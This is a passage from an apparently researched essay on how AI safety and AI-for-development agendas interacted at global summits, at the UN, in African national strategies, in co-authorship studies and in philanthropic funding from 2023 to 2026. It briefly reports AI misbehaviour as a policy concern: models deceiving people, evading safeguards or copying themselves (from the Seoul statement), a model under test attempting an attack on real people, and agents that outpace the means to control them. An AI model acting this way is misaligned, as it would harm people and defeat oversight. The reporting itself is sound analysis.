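He is a little unfair to the British institute, which did put discrimination on its first list of tests. His evidence that the word had already affected European law is also thin, because he compares the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act with a December 2023 press release, and people word laws and press releases differently. His argument about openness is stronger. The institute promised to share its findings with governments, regulators and companies, and with the public where appropriate, but that would not have helped the job applicant.

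Deepak P. was mainly defending the subjects of AI ethics, but the same question applies to development. British officials advertised the £80 million as money for "safe and responsible AI projects", and the president of IDRC promised "safe and responsible AI innovations". In the same announcement, IDRC defined responsible AI as "ethical, inclusive and sustainable", without mentioning safety. The projects were university laboratories, fellowships, language data and policy advice, much as in AI4D's first phase. In November 2023, at least, development funders had adopted the summit's word "safe" without changing what they funded.

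## 2024 to 2026: the global summits turn from safety to development

Bletchley became the first of a series. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits, and the subject shifted each time. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a set of essays from the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, counted the references to AI safety in each summit's main declaration. They found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. (They seem to have counted "safe" along with "safety", since the Paris statement uses "safety" four times and "safe" twice.)

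Development took the place of safety in the summits' programmes, but only partly in what governments signed.

### Seoul and Paris

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten rich countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), in which they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments.

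The next day, ministers from 27 countries, this time including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, went into more detail in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). They named two ways a model could pose severe risks. It could give real help to terrorists or other private groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to define the thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless developers mitigated them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

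Further down, the same ministers promised to share AI's benefits fairly, do joint research with developing countries and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. Development and catastrophic risk were in separate sections, but one line under "Safety" connected them. In it, the ministers recognised that safety tests should take account of the world's cultural and linguistic diversity, though they attached no budget to this. The idea is close to the joint project that nobody set up at Bletchley, which would have run safety tests in languages such as Swahili.

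France called its meeting, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists six priorities. The first is making AI accessible to reduce digital divides, and the rest concern trustworthy AI, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories presented the programme as a way to advance the Sustainable Development Goals. They also launched a platform for "public interest AI", which would offer shared data, models and technical help.

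The Paris statement gave safety one short paragraph. The signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the companies' commitments and promised to keep working on risks to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. The statement does not mention weapons, loss of human oversight or the thresholds that ministers had wanted in time for Paris. Krishnamurthy reported in *AI Action Summit* that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

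The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The British government wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. Vice President J.D. Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that Europe's rules could hold back innovation. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. So the two governments that had done most to build safety institutes dropped "safety" from the institutes' names well before a developing country hosted a summit.

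### New Delhi

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It was enormous. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000 and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) at 300,000, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley. Seven working groups prepared it:

- Human capital, on teaching skills and retraining workers.
- Inclusion, on access to AI for people who lack it.
- Safe and trusted AI.
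- Resilience, on systems that use less energy and fewer natural resources.
- Science, on sharing research infrastructure between countries.
- Democratising AI resources, on affordable computing power, data and models.
- Economic growth and social good, on finding useful applications and copying them elsewhere.

Safety therefore appeared in the title of only one of the seven working groups, alongside trust. The declaration dropped the word from the matching section, which is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The working group had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of tools for testing AI in poorer countries. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" of tools, benchmarks and best practices, which is probably the same idea under another name.

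Reports differ on how many signed because governments kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 signatories on 21 February and 91 a few days later. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

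| | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Signatories | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| African countries among them | Leaders: none. Ministers: 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Notable absences | China | United States, Britain | Nigeria, South Africa |
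| References to AI safety | 14 (leaders' text) | 6 | 0 |
| Sustainable Development Goals | Mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last row is surprising because the governments that met in Delhi to talk about impact signed a text that doesn't mention the Sustainable Development Goals, poverty, hunger, health, developing countries or the word "risk". They mostly endorsed adoption, writing that wide use of AI could "drive economic and social development" and welcoming schemes to spread applications, skills and computing power. Governments at Bletchley had suggested that development would follow once specialists made AI safe, while those in Delhi suggested that it would follow once enough people used AI. Neither text gives much help in judging whether a particular tool benefits the people it is for.

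This may be part of why the United States could sign. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and Brookings notes that the declaration's schemes are voluntary. Britain also signed, although its stated objections to the Paris text seem to apply at least as strongly to this one.

### The case that Delhi corrected a rich-country agenda

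Singh and colleagues describe the earlier summits as conversations about how to develop and govern the most advanced models. A few companies in a few countries make those models. A health minister from a country that makes none could agree that they should be safe but had little to add. India asked how AI could reach people earlier technology had missed, who controls the computing power and data, and whether the rules would suit countries that only use the technology. The number of African signatories suggests that more governments expected to benefit, although the declaration was also easy to sign because it imposed no obligations.

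India also got two voluntary commitments from thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian firm Sarvam AI. The companies would publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and improve their testing in neglected languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that the second commitment includes building datasets and benchmarks for this testing. The second commitment is similar to the single line from Seoul that had linked safety testing to development, though the companies presented it as a way to improve effectiveness.

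Another result was the Global AI Impact Commons, a public collection of projects that have already helped farmers, students or patients. Each entry uses the same format to list the project's outcomes, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries whose legal systems, like India's, have English roots. If a ministry in Nairobi can see what a project required, it is less likely to pay for a pilot that leads to nothing.

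But a collection of successes is weak evidence. Most of the projects Lin and colleagues studied never produced a tool in regular use, and such projects would be unlikely to appear in a collection like this. In their essay on the Commons, Mittal and Singh say it should also include failures, and should have secure funding and someone to check the entries.

The speeches in Delhi were more about development than the largest investments were. Companies announced over $200 billion of investment, much of it for data centres. Ranjan, another contributor to the Carnegie collection, cites estimates that Indian data centres will raise their yearly water use from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion by 2030. India's official think tank had reported in 2019 that almost 600 million Indians lived with high or extreme water stress. The data centres may still be worth building, but they could compete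 for groundwater with some of the farmers the summit was meant to help.

### The case that the summits dropped the hard questions

The Seoul ministers said two questions needed answers: when a model becomes too dangerous to release without safeguards, and what governments should do about a model that evades oversight. Neither the Paris text nor the Delhi text addresses them. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and Brookings called the summit more of a trade show than a policy conference. The questions were still pressing five months after Delhi, when a model under test at the British institute attempted its attack on real people.

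One reply is that safety work continued elsewhere. The American centre still convenes the network of institutes, and Brookings lists several Delhi sessions on testing and evaluation. Companies and institutes can run tests without a declaration. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, so another paragraph about thresholds might not have changed any company's behaviour.

That reply is stronger on technical research than on politics. The summits were among the few places where officials from Kenya, Indonesia or Brazil could discuss dangerous capabilities with the governments that test for them. If that discussion moves into a network of institutes, countries without institutes are left out. The Safe and Trusted AI group had recognized this, and so wanted a commons for testing in poorer countries.

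It would also be unfair to blame developing countries for the change. References to safety fell by more than half at the Paris summit, which a rich country hosted, and the loudest complaints about safety there came from Washington. India wanted to talk about access, the American government wanted to sell American AI and avoid global rules, and a declaration about adoption suited both. The change was not the result of anyone weighing safety against development and finding development more important.

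### How much the safety report says about access

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) helps show whether the two agendas had merged beyond the summit declarations. Governments set up the series at Bletchley to give themselves a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, led this edition and presented it in Delhi. The report opens with forewords by Bengio, a British minister and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister.

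In his foreword, "Enabling equitable access to AI for all", Vaishnaw writes that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. He calls responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data essential. He also approves of the usual tools of AI safety, such as dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments like those in companies' Responsible Scaling Policies. The foreword uses the word "safety" freely, unlike the declaration his government drafted.

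The report itself has sections on eight kinds of risk: crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and effects on human autonomy. None is about access or development. The opening pages give figures on who uses AI, but only as background. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, and in some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. The report also acknowledges that AI already helps in healthcare and education, though unevenly, and repeats the argument made at Bletchley that AI's full benefits depend on managing the risks.

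The 2026 International AI Safety Report is deliberately narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It keeps to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and refers readers interested in wider effects to the United Nations' scientific panel. The narrower scope is defensible, since a report on everything would probably be worse on each subject. But within that scope, the report could treat a clinic chatbot's mistakes in Swahili as a reliability problem, while leaving out clinics that have no chatbot.

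The choice wasn't due to ignorance of the other side. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated members of the advisory panel, and the African Centre for Technology Studies was among the reviewers. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, and Charlotte Stix, a member of the writing group, had argued years earlier against splitting AI research into near-term and long-term camps.

### The United Nations tries to do both

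The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus before the Seoul summit. Its title, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", presents safety as a quality of the systems and development as their purpose. In September 2024 members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They set up the Dialogue in 2025. Its mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides.

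The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before the meeting, UN News asked whether AI could benefit everyone "safely, fairly and without causing 'catastrophic harm'" (reprinted in Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026). More than 3,000 people came, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

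The scientific panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the meeting. The panel has 40 members from every UN region. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises findings that concern both safety and development. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The panel made no policy recommendations because the co-chairs thought they would politicise its evidence.

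One panel member joined the two agendas in a single argument. Song Haitao, who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai, said that the uneven spread of infrastructure and advanced models had left countries of the Global South short of the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, according to a Chinese-language dispatch by 王 and 陈 (2026), *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*. On this view, the ability to test AI is something poor countries lack, like electricity or engineers, and a development agency could pay for it. The point is a good one, but it also served a diplomatic purpose, since Song went on to praise China's own capacity-building work and the dispatch comes from China's state news agency.

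The preparations showed that the participants were still far apart on priorities. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most of the other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking is unsurprising, because many of them represent people who use little AI. But it means that the pressure to discuss safety at the UN comes mainly from people without a vote there.

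"Safety" also changed meaning again. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres named it first among his four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency. But he particularly emphasized children's safety and proposed a pledge on it. CADE's list of recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary includes AI divides, capacity, human rights and children, but not loss of control.

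The ITU's AI for Good summit ran from 7 to 10 July at the same exhibition centre, overlapping with the Dialogue's second day. Its programme covered the security of AI agents, testing and benchmarking, infrastructure, and misinformation. None of the leading AI laboratories was on the list of organisations at the first summit in 2017. In 2026, the ITU set up an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 people. Its members include Jack Clark of Anthropic, the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, and several presidents, including Rwanda's Paul Kagame. The commission chose to prioritise connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This is a worthy and long-standing aim for a telecommunications agency, but it makes little use of what someone from an AI safety company might know.

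The UN Dialogue brought the two agendas together more fully than any of the summits since Bletchley, but mostly as separate items on the programme. It had four themes: opportunities, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. According to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the sessions on opportunities and on divides ran at the same hour, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them. At a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants saw the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape the rules, while others found the talk abstract.

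Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* disputes an assumption shared by the UN and Delhi, that more access to AI is good in itself and that lacking it is simply a deficit. The group, which works on human rights and technology, thinks the order of the themes reflected this assumption by putting opportunities and divides ahead of safety and rights. It also thinks the discussion hid the question of which companies profit when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. This is Ben Green's earlier complaint about "social good" on a larger scale. The criticism is fair to the Delhi text but a little harsh on the UN co-chairs, who concluded, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, that countries need capacity as well as access, and that opportunities must be weighed against risks.

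### What is planned for 2027

Two meetings will take up the subject in 2027. One is the second UN Dialogue, due in New York in May. Diplomats from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair it. The General Assembly has not authorized the Dialogue beyond that session, although the scientific panel has a three-year term.

Switzerland will host the fifth summit of the Bletchley series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back the word "safe". La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland also wants to stress the participation of developing countries. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according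 to Swissinfo.

In the Carnegie essays, Bharadwaj suggests that the Geneva summit discuss an institution modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, that would audit AI models for the whole world. Testing is expensive, and mostly large companies and state institutes can afford it. A shared institution would give regulators in poor countries test results that take local conditions into account. The Swiss government later chose Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's former director-general, as its delegate for the summit. The choice may be unrelated to the proposal, and the Swiss announcement doesn't mention such an institution.

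### What African governments put in their strategies

The governments' preference for capacity-building at the UN matches what African governments have written at home. The most detailed evidence comes from *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, published in July 2026, in which Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan examined national AI strategies from 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the Union between 2023 and 2026. Their title plays on effective altruists' term for ranking causes, and they thank people at an effective altruism conference in London.

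They read every document in full and graded it by hand, because they judged the collection too small and too varied for software to sort reliably. For each strategy they recorded:

1. its tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious);
2. how strongly it presents AI as a driver of economic development;
3. how prominent safety is, in a wide sense that includes ethics and governance;
4. how specific it is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

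They also split safety into two kinds. "Proximate" safety concerns harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural" safety concerns longer-term dangers, such as a few states or companies gaining too much power, governments losing democratic accountability, or advanced systems pursuing goals of their own.

All 14 strategies scored "high" on development. So did the speeches and statements of every government except Morocco's, which scored "medium". The grades for safety varied much more:

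| Safety grade | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Four governments gave safety more room in their strategies than in their public statements, and only South Africa did the reverse. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber" worries him more than AI does.

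When governments discussed safety at all, they mostly discussed immediate harms. Iluobe and Selvan found little on structural dangers in any of the documents. That finding seems right about loss of control but a bit too strong about power. They report that Kenya's strategy treats "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems for government, which sound like structural concerns in local vocabulary. The grades also depend on two people's judgement, and the study has no comparison group. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first. The Delhi declaration, which the governments of most rich countries signed, would presumably get a "low" for safety on the same scale.

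Iluobe and Selvan accept part of the usual explanation for the governments' priorities, that a country short of clinics and electricity can leave AI safety until later. But they object that some of the harms have already arrived. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for instance, doctored audio clips and automated accounts helped to inflame ethnic tension. They also think technology companies have influenced which issues governments see as urgent. Their most convincing explanation is that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit laws that regulators already know how to use, whereas there is no obvious bill a minister could introduce to address the concentration of AI power.

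For the most extreme risks, the luxury argument is stronger than Iluobe and Selvan allow. No African government can stop a laboratory in California from training a dangerous model, so a chapter on loss of control in Zambia's AI strategy would change very little. Iluobe and Selvan concede that no single country can manage structural risks, and conclude that African governments should push for a place in the forums where others are setting the rules. They warn that countries that wait may find the standards, contracts and infrastructure already fixed. As of 2026, only one African country belonged to the international network of safety institutes, and most African states had no AI strategy.

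## 2025 and 2026: who works on both, and how few they are

Papers and grants are better evidence of who works on both development and safety than the texts governments sign, because a government can sign a text about both without employing anyone who works on both. Researchers have started to count the papers, but the two largest counts compare AI safety with AI ethics and leave out AI for good.

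### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general and five cover language processing. The other three are AIES and FAccT, the main ethics conferences, and SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The sorting took three steps:

1. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "predictive policing". They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one.
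2. A language model read each title and abstract and dropped papers whose main subject was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. They scored each remaining paper by the share of its matched terms that were safety terms. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between meant mixed.

This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored authors the same way, based on all their papers together, and excluded anyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 people.

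They then built a co-authorship network, in which each author is a point and a line joins any two people who have written a paper together. Of the lines, 83.1% joined two people from the same community. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to community, about half would have, because the two groups are similar in size.

That is a large gap, but it describes fewer people than it seems to. More than half of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 of them, had mixed scores, and the 83.1% apparently leaves them out. The paper also gives a figure for each side: 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 links between the two communities, those percentages imply about 277 links inside safety and 214 inside ethics, and

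$$\frac{277 + 214}{277 + 214 + 100} = 83.1\%$$

The three figures are exactly consistent if the count leaves out mixed authors' links. So four in five is the rate among specialists, and about half of the regular authors aren't specialists.

However, a mixed score is easy to get. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, but both can describe the same subject, so someone who writes about explaining a model's decisions could count as mixed without knowing anyone in the other community. The keywords can't distinguish that person from someone who connects the two fields.

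Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors were connected within five steps through shared co-authors. They found that 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. Only 15.0% of ethics-ethics pairs were connected, so by this measure the typical ethics researcher was slightly closer to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Safety researchers were more tightly knit, with 23.6% of pairs connected, which fits what Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton had reported about the safety community.

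### Why a few departures could matter

The percentage of links within a community doesn't show how easily the links between communities could disappear. In an invented example, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan work on safety, and Eve, Femi, Gita and Hugo work on ethics. They have 12 co-author links, ten within a community and two between communities, so 83% are within a community, as in the real network. Within each community, people can reach one another without going through Dan.

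| | Dan has both outside links | Ana has one and Dan has the other |
|---|---|---|
| Links inside a community | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Safety-ethics pairs with a route between them | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| The same after Dan retires | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

In the left-hand column, every route between the communities goes through Dan. When he leaves, the remaining seven people can still work, publish and get promoted, but none of them can hear about the other field through a colleague's colleague. In the right-hand column, Ana's link is enough to keep everyone in touch.

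The real network looks more like the left-hand column. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors, roughly 230 people, are on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. The top 1%, fewer than 50 people, are on 58.0%. The paper's abstract attributes over 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the percentages in the underlying table are for authors.

The divide does not explain this concentration. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the routes. A professor with dozens of co-authors is on most routes between any two groups. *What holds AI safety together?*, a small study by social science doctoral students, found a similar pattern within AI safety. Its network of 200 well-known papers had 1,815 authors. Fewer than one in ten had more than one affiliation, but they made up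 over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect the rest.

Contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a small number of busy people, as it probably does between most research groups. The evidence that the two fields are separate is stronger than the evidence that contact between them is unusually fragile.

### What the two fields write about

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the text of 3,555 papers, because people can read each other's work without writing papers together. It includes preprints because conference proceedings miss much of what safety researchers post online. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything in the AIES and FAccT proceedings from 2018 to July 2025. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual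 researchers.

The two sets of papers have much in common. Both fields worry that nobody can explain what a model does. Ethics researchers tend to ask whether someone a program has turned down could act on the explanation, while safety researchers look inside the model to monitor and control it. Both fields distrust benchmarks, and both study distributional shift, where a model is used in conditions unlike those in its training data. Safety researchers measure how much performance drops, and ethics researchers measure whether it drops more for some groups of people.

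The differences are mostly as expected. Only ethics papers discussed participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help plan it, or the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. Only safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk, and worries about AI systems improving themselves or colluding with each other appeared almost entirely in safety papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used a language model to give each paper two scores, each out of four, for how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They counted a three or four as high.

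| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The 3,373 papers are 95.4% of those with a full text. Coexistence means placing the other field's concerns next to one's own without discussing them, and bridging means building a joint account. Confrontation means rejecting the other field's framing, as in a paper arguing that fears about loss of control are based on abilities that AI systems often lack. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, at 1.48% against 0.34%, but confrontation was rare in both fields, despite the conflict suggested by newspaper coverage in 2023.

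The 95.4% needs careful reading because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions, but their marks can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on the internal circuits of a language model has no particular reason to discuss housing discrimination, yet it gets the same mark as a paper by someone hostile to ethicists. Comparing the figure with one for two neighbouring fields that nobody describes as divided would help interpret it. The marks are also rough. The two researchers' judgements at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their marks.

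The bridging and confrontational papers are mostly about values, such as whose preferences a system should learn and who may decide. None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers dealt with robustness against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. There is bridging work to do on robustness, because safeguards can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech had made language models more biased against marginalised groups, a problem that a safety engineer or a fairness researcher could miss when working alone.

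### Where AI for good would be in these counts

Roytburg and Miller deliberately excluded AI for good when they sorted papers. They instructed the language model to exclude any paper that was "merely an application of AI to another domain". Their ethics terms include "AI in healthcare" and "AI in education", so a paper about a diagnostic tool for clinics could have passed the keyword stage and then failed the next one. Their twelve conferences also omit GoodIT and EAAMO, the two social-good conferences that Deepak P. lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come a little closer to covering AI for good, since they name the worldwide distribution of AI's benefits as a question that ethics and safety each study in isolation, but they collected no development papers either.

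Other studies have counted AI-for-good research on its own. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Shi, Wang and Fang, 2020) sorted more than 1,000 papers by technique and by eight areas of use. *Beyond Good Intentions* (2023) matched language technology papers to the Sustainable Development Goals. Neither study set out to measure links with safety research. *Whose fairness?* (2026) shows where AI bias researchers work. The United States had 1,145 of them, on 389 papers, while Africa, South Asia and Latin America had few and were marginal in the collaboration network. So even a strong link between safety and ethics would mostly connect safety researchers to other people in rich countries.

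Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who work on both AI for good and AI safety. It would be fairly easy to take the papers that Shi and colleagues collected, add recent ones, and look for authors who also appear in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety set. The overlap would probably be smaller than the one between safety and ethics, because safety and ethics researchers both study the faults of AI models, while an AI-for-good paper on crop disease is usually about crops. The lack of a public quarrel between AI for good and AI safety could make the overlap larger, though probably not by much.

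Such a count would also miss people, because much development work produces an app, a policy or a grant report instead of a paper. And it would include Stefano Ermon of Stanford as someone who connects the two fields, although he seems to have kept his poverty maps and his safety work apart. For AI for good, the better evidence is the handful of projects that try to join the subjects, and who pays for them.

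### New money for the ground between

On 19 June 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, invited proposals on what transformative AI could mean for the health and incomes of the world's poor. Mousa (2026) announced the call in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* for the team that compares causes within global health. In a fuller version of the call, Coefficient Giving sets aside $10-30 million and acknowledges that, although it thinks AI could transform the world within years, "the vast majority" of its work on health, science and economic growth doesn't focus on that possibility.

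Given the funder's history, this isn't surprising. Worldview diversification had given each cause its own staff and standards, and the health staff had no particular reason to read AI forecasts. The call describes several futures that they might have to plan for:

- AI compresses decades of medical discovery into a few years. The delays then come from clinical trials, regulators and distribution, which poor countries would need to start strengthening now.
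- Growth becomes so fast that ending poverty is technically possible, but nothing guarantees that the poor get a share.
- AI takes over call-centre work and outsourced programming, and factories move back to rich countries. Countries that expected to grow through such jobs lose the jobs and the taxes on them.

The last of these is close to the question that Prunkl and Whittlestone's four-part scheme had room for in 2020 but neither community had taken up. The call's examples of suitable grants include a quarterly tracker of pay and employment in outsourcing, and research on how a government with a weak tax office could replace lost income tax. It also suggests a one- or two-week course for doctoral students, a fellow working inside a ministry or international body, and a small team to design a global institution that would bring AI's benefits to the poor.

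The funder excludes two kinds of work from the call. Extinction-level dangers belong to its Navigating Transformative AI fund, so this call covers effects that are drastic but not catastrophic. "AI for good" tools in health, education or farming stay with the regular health grants, although a later call might cover them. Conversely, Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance excludes work without major relevance to global catastrophic risk.

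Some projects have no obvious funder, even though the limits on each call make sense. A call open to every health chatbot would get too many applications, and the people who judge tax research are not the right people to judge research on deceptive models. But a Kenyan team might want to find out how easily patients can push a clinic chatbot into giving dangerous advice in Swahili. The new call excludes work that mainly deploys a tool, and the governance call covers only catastrophic risks. The regular health staff could fund the project, but they would have to weigh it against spending on malaria nets.

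The funding is also lopsided. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes a $1 billion commitment to the charities that GiveWell recommends, and the funder expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and related work in 2026. Work that combines the two gets between one and three cents for each dollar committed to either. The amounts are still not trivial, since AI4D Africa started with about $16 million and the call offers up to $10 million to a single new organisation. The call also applies the funder's old test of neglectedness, which this time favours work on poor countries.

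### An African definition of AI safety

African researchers were meanwhile writing their own account of what safety should cover. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 co-authors, whose affiliations form a small link between the two communities. One is Matthew Smith, who co-wrote the Canadian white paper that led to AI4D. Others come from Research ICT Africa and Niyel, which AI4D had funded, and from AI governance groups at Oxford and Cambridge. A co-authorship count that included development research would show a cluster here.

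They define AI safety as a "socio-technical discourse" about significant threats to the security of people and the environment. They take three headings from the 2025 International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk) and list African cases under each.

Their examples of malicious use include police face recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe, hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war, and Ghanaian fraudsters who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams, as well as dependence on foreign companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Microsoft, which own or are building much of the cloud infrastructure. Malfunctions include a diagnostic tool that stops working during power cuts, and models that perform badly because their training data came from Europe and America. The systemic risks are lost call-centre jobs, data centres' water use, and electronic waste.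 One dump in Accra receives an estimated 15,000 tons of this waste.

One section, headed "Risks of militarization, abuse and loss of control", covers drones that kill civilians, unaccountable mercenaries, and armed groups that might seize military AI by raiding a base. Safety researchers would expect that heading to cover AI systems that escape human oversight, but in each of these cases control of the technology is lost to other people. That reading of "loss of control" is reasonable in the Sahel, where such raids happen, and it suggests that two readers could agree on a phrase while picturing different disasters.

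The list may be too long. If old circuit boards are an AI safety issue, it is hard to think of a harm that isn't. A government that takes the whole list seriously would have to rank it, which Segun and colleagues don't do. Even a rough ranking would make the African agenda stronger.

The recommendations are narrower than the list. They are a human-rights approach to AI policy, an African AI safety institute, public education, an early-warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, and a yearly African Union forum with a mandate of at least ten years. Two of them would overlap with what safety institutes already do. The institute would seek enough computing power to test the most advanced models, which African groups now find difficult because the continent has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The early-warning system would come with tests in more than 25 African languages,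 the kind of testing ministers had endorsed in Seoul.

In data from 2021 to 2023, Segun and colleagues found that only 11 of 41 African countries had done anything on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Kenya was the only country with a government policy, government action and work outside government.

### Two kinds of funder in Cape Town

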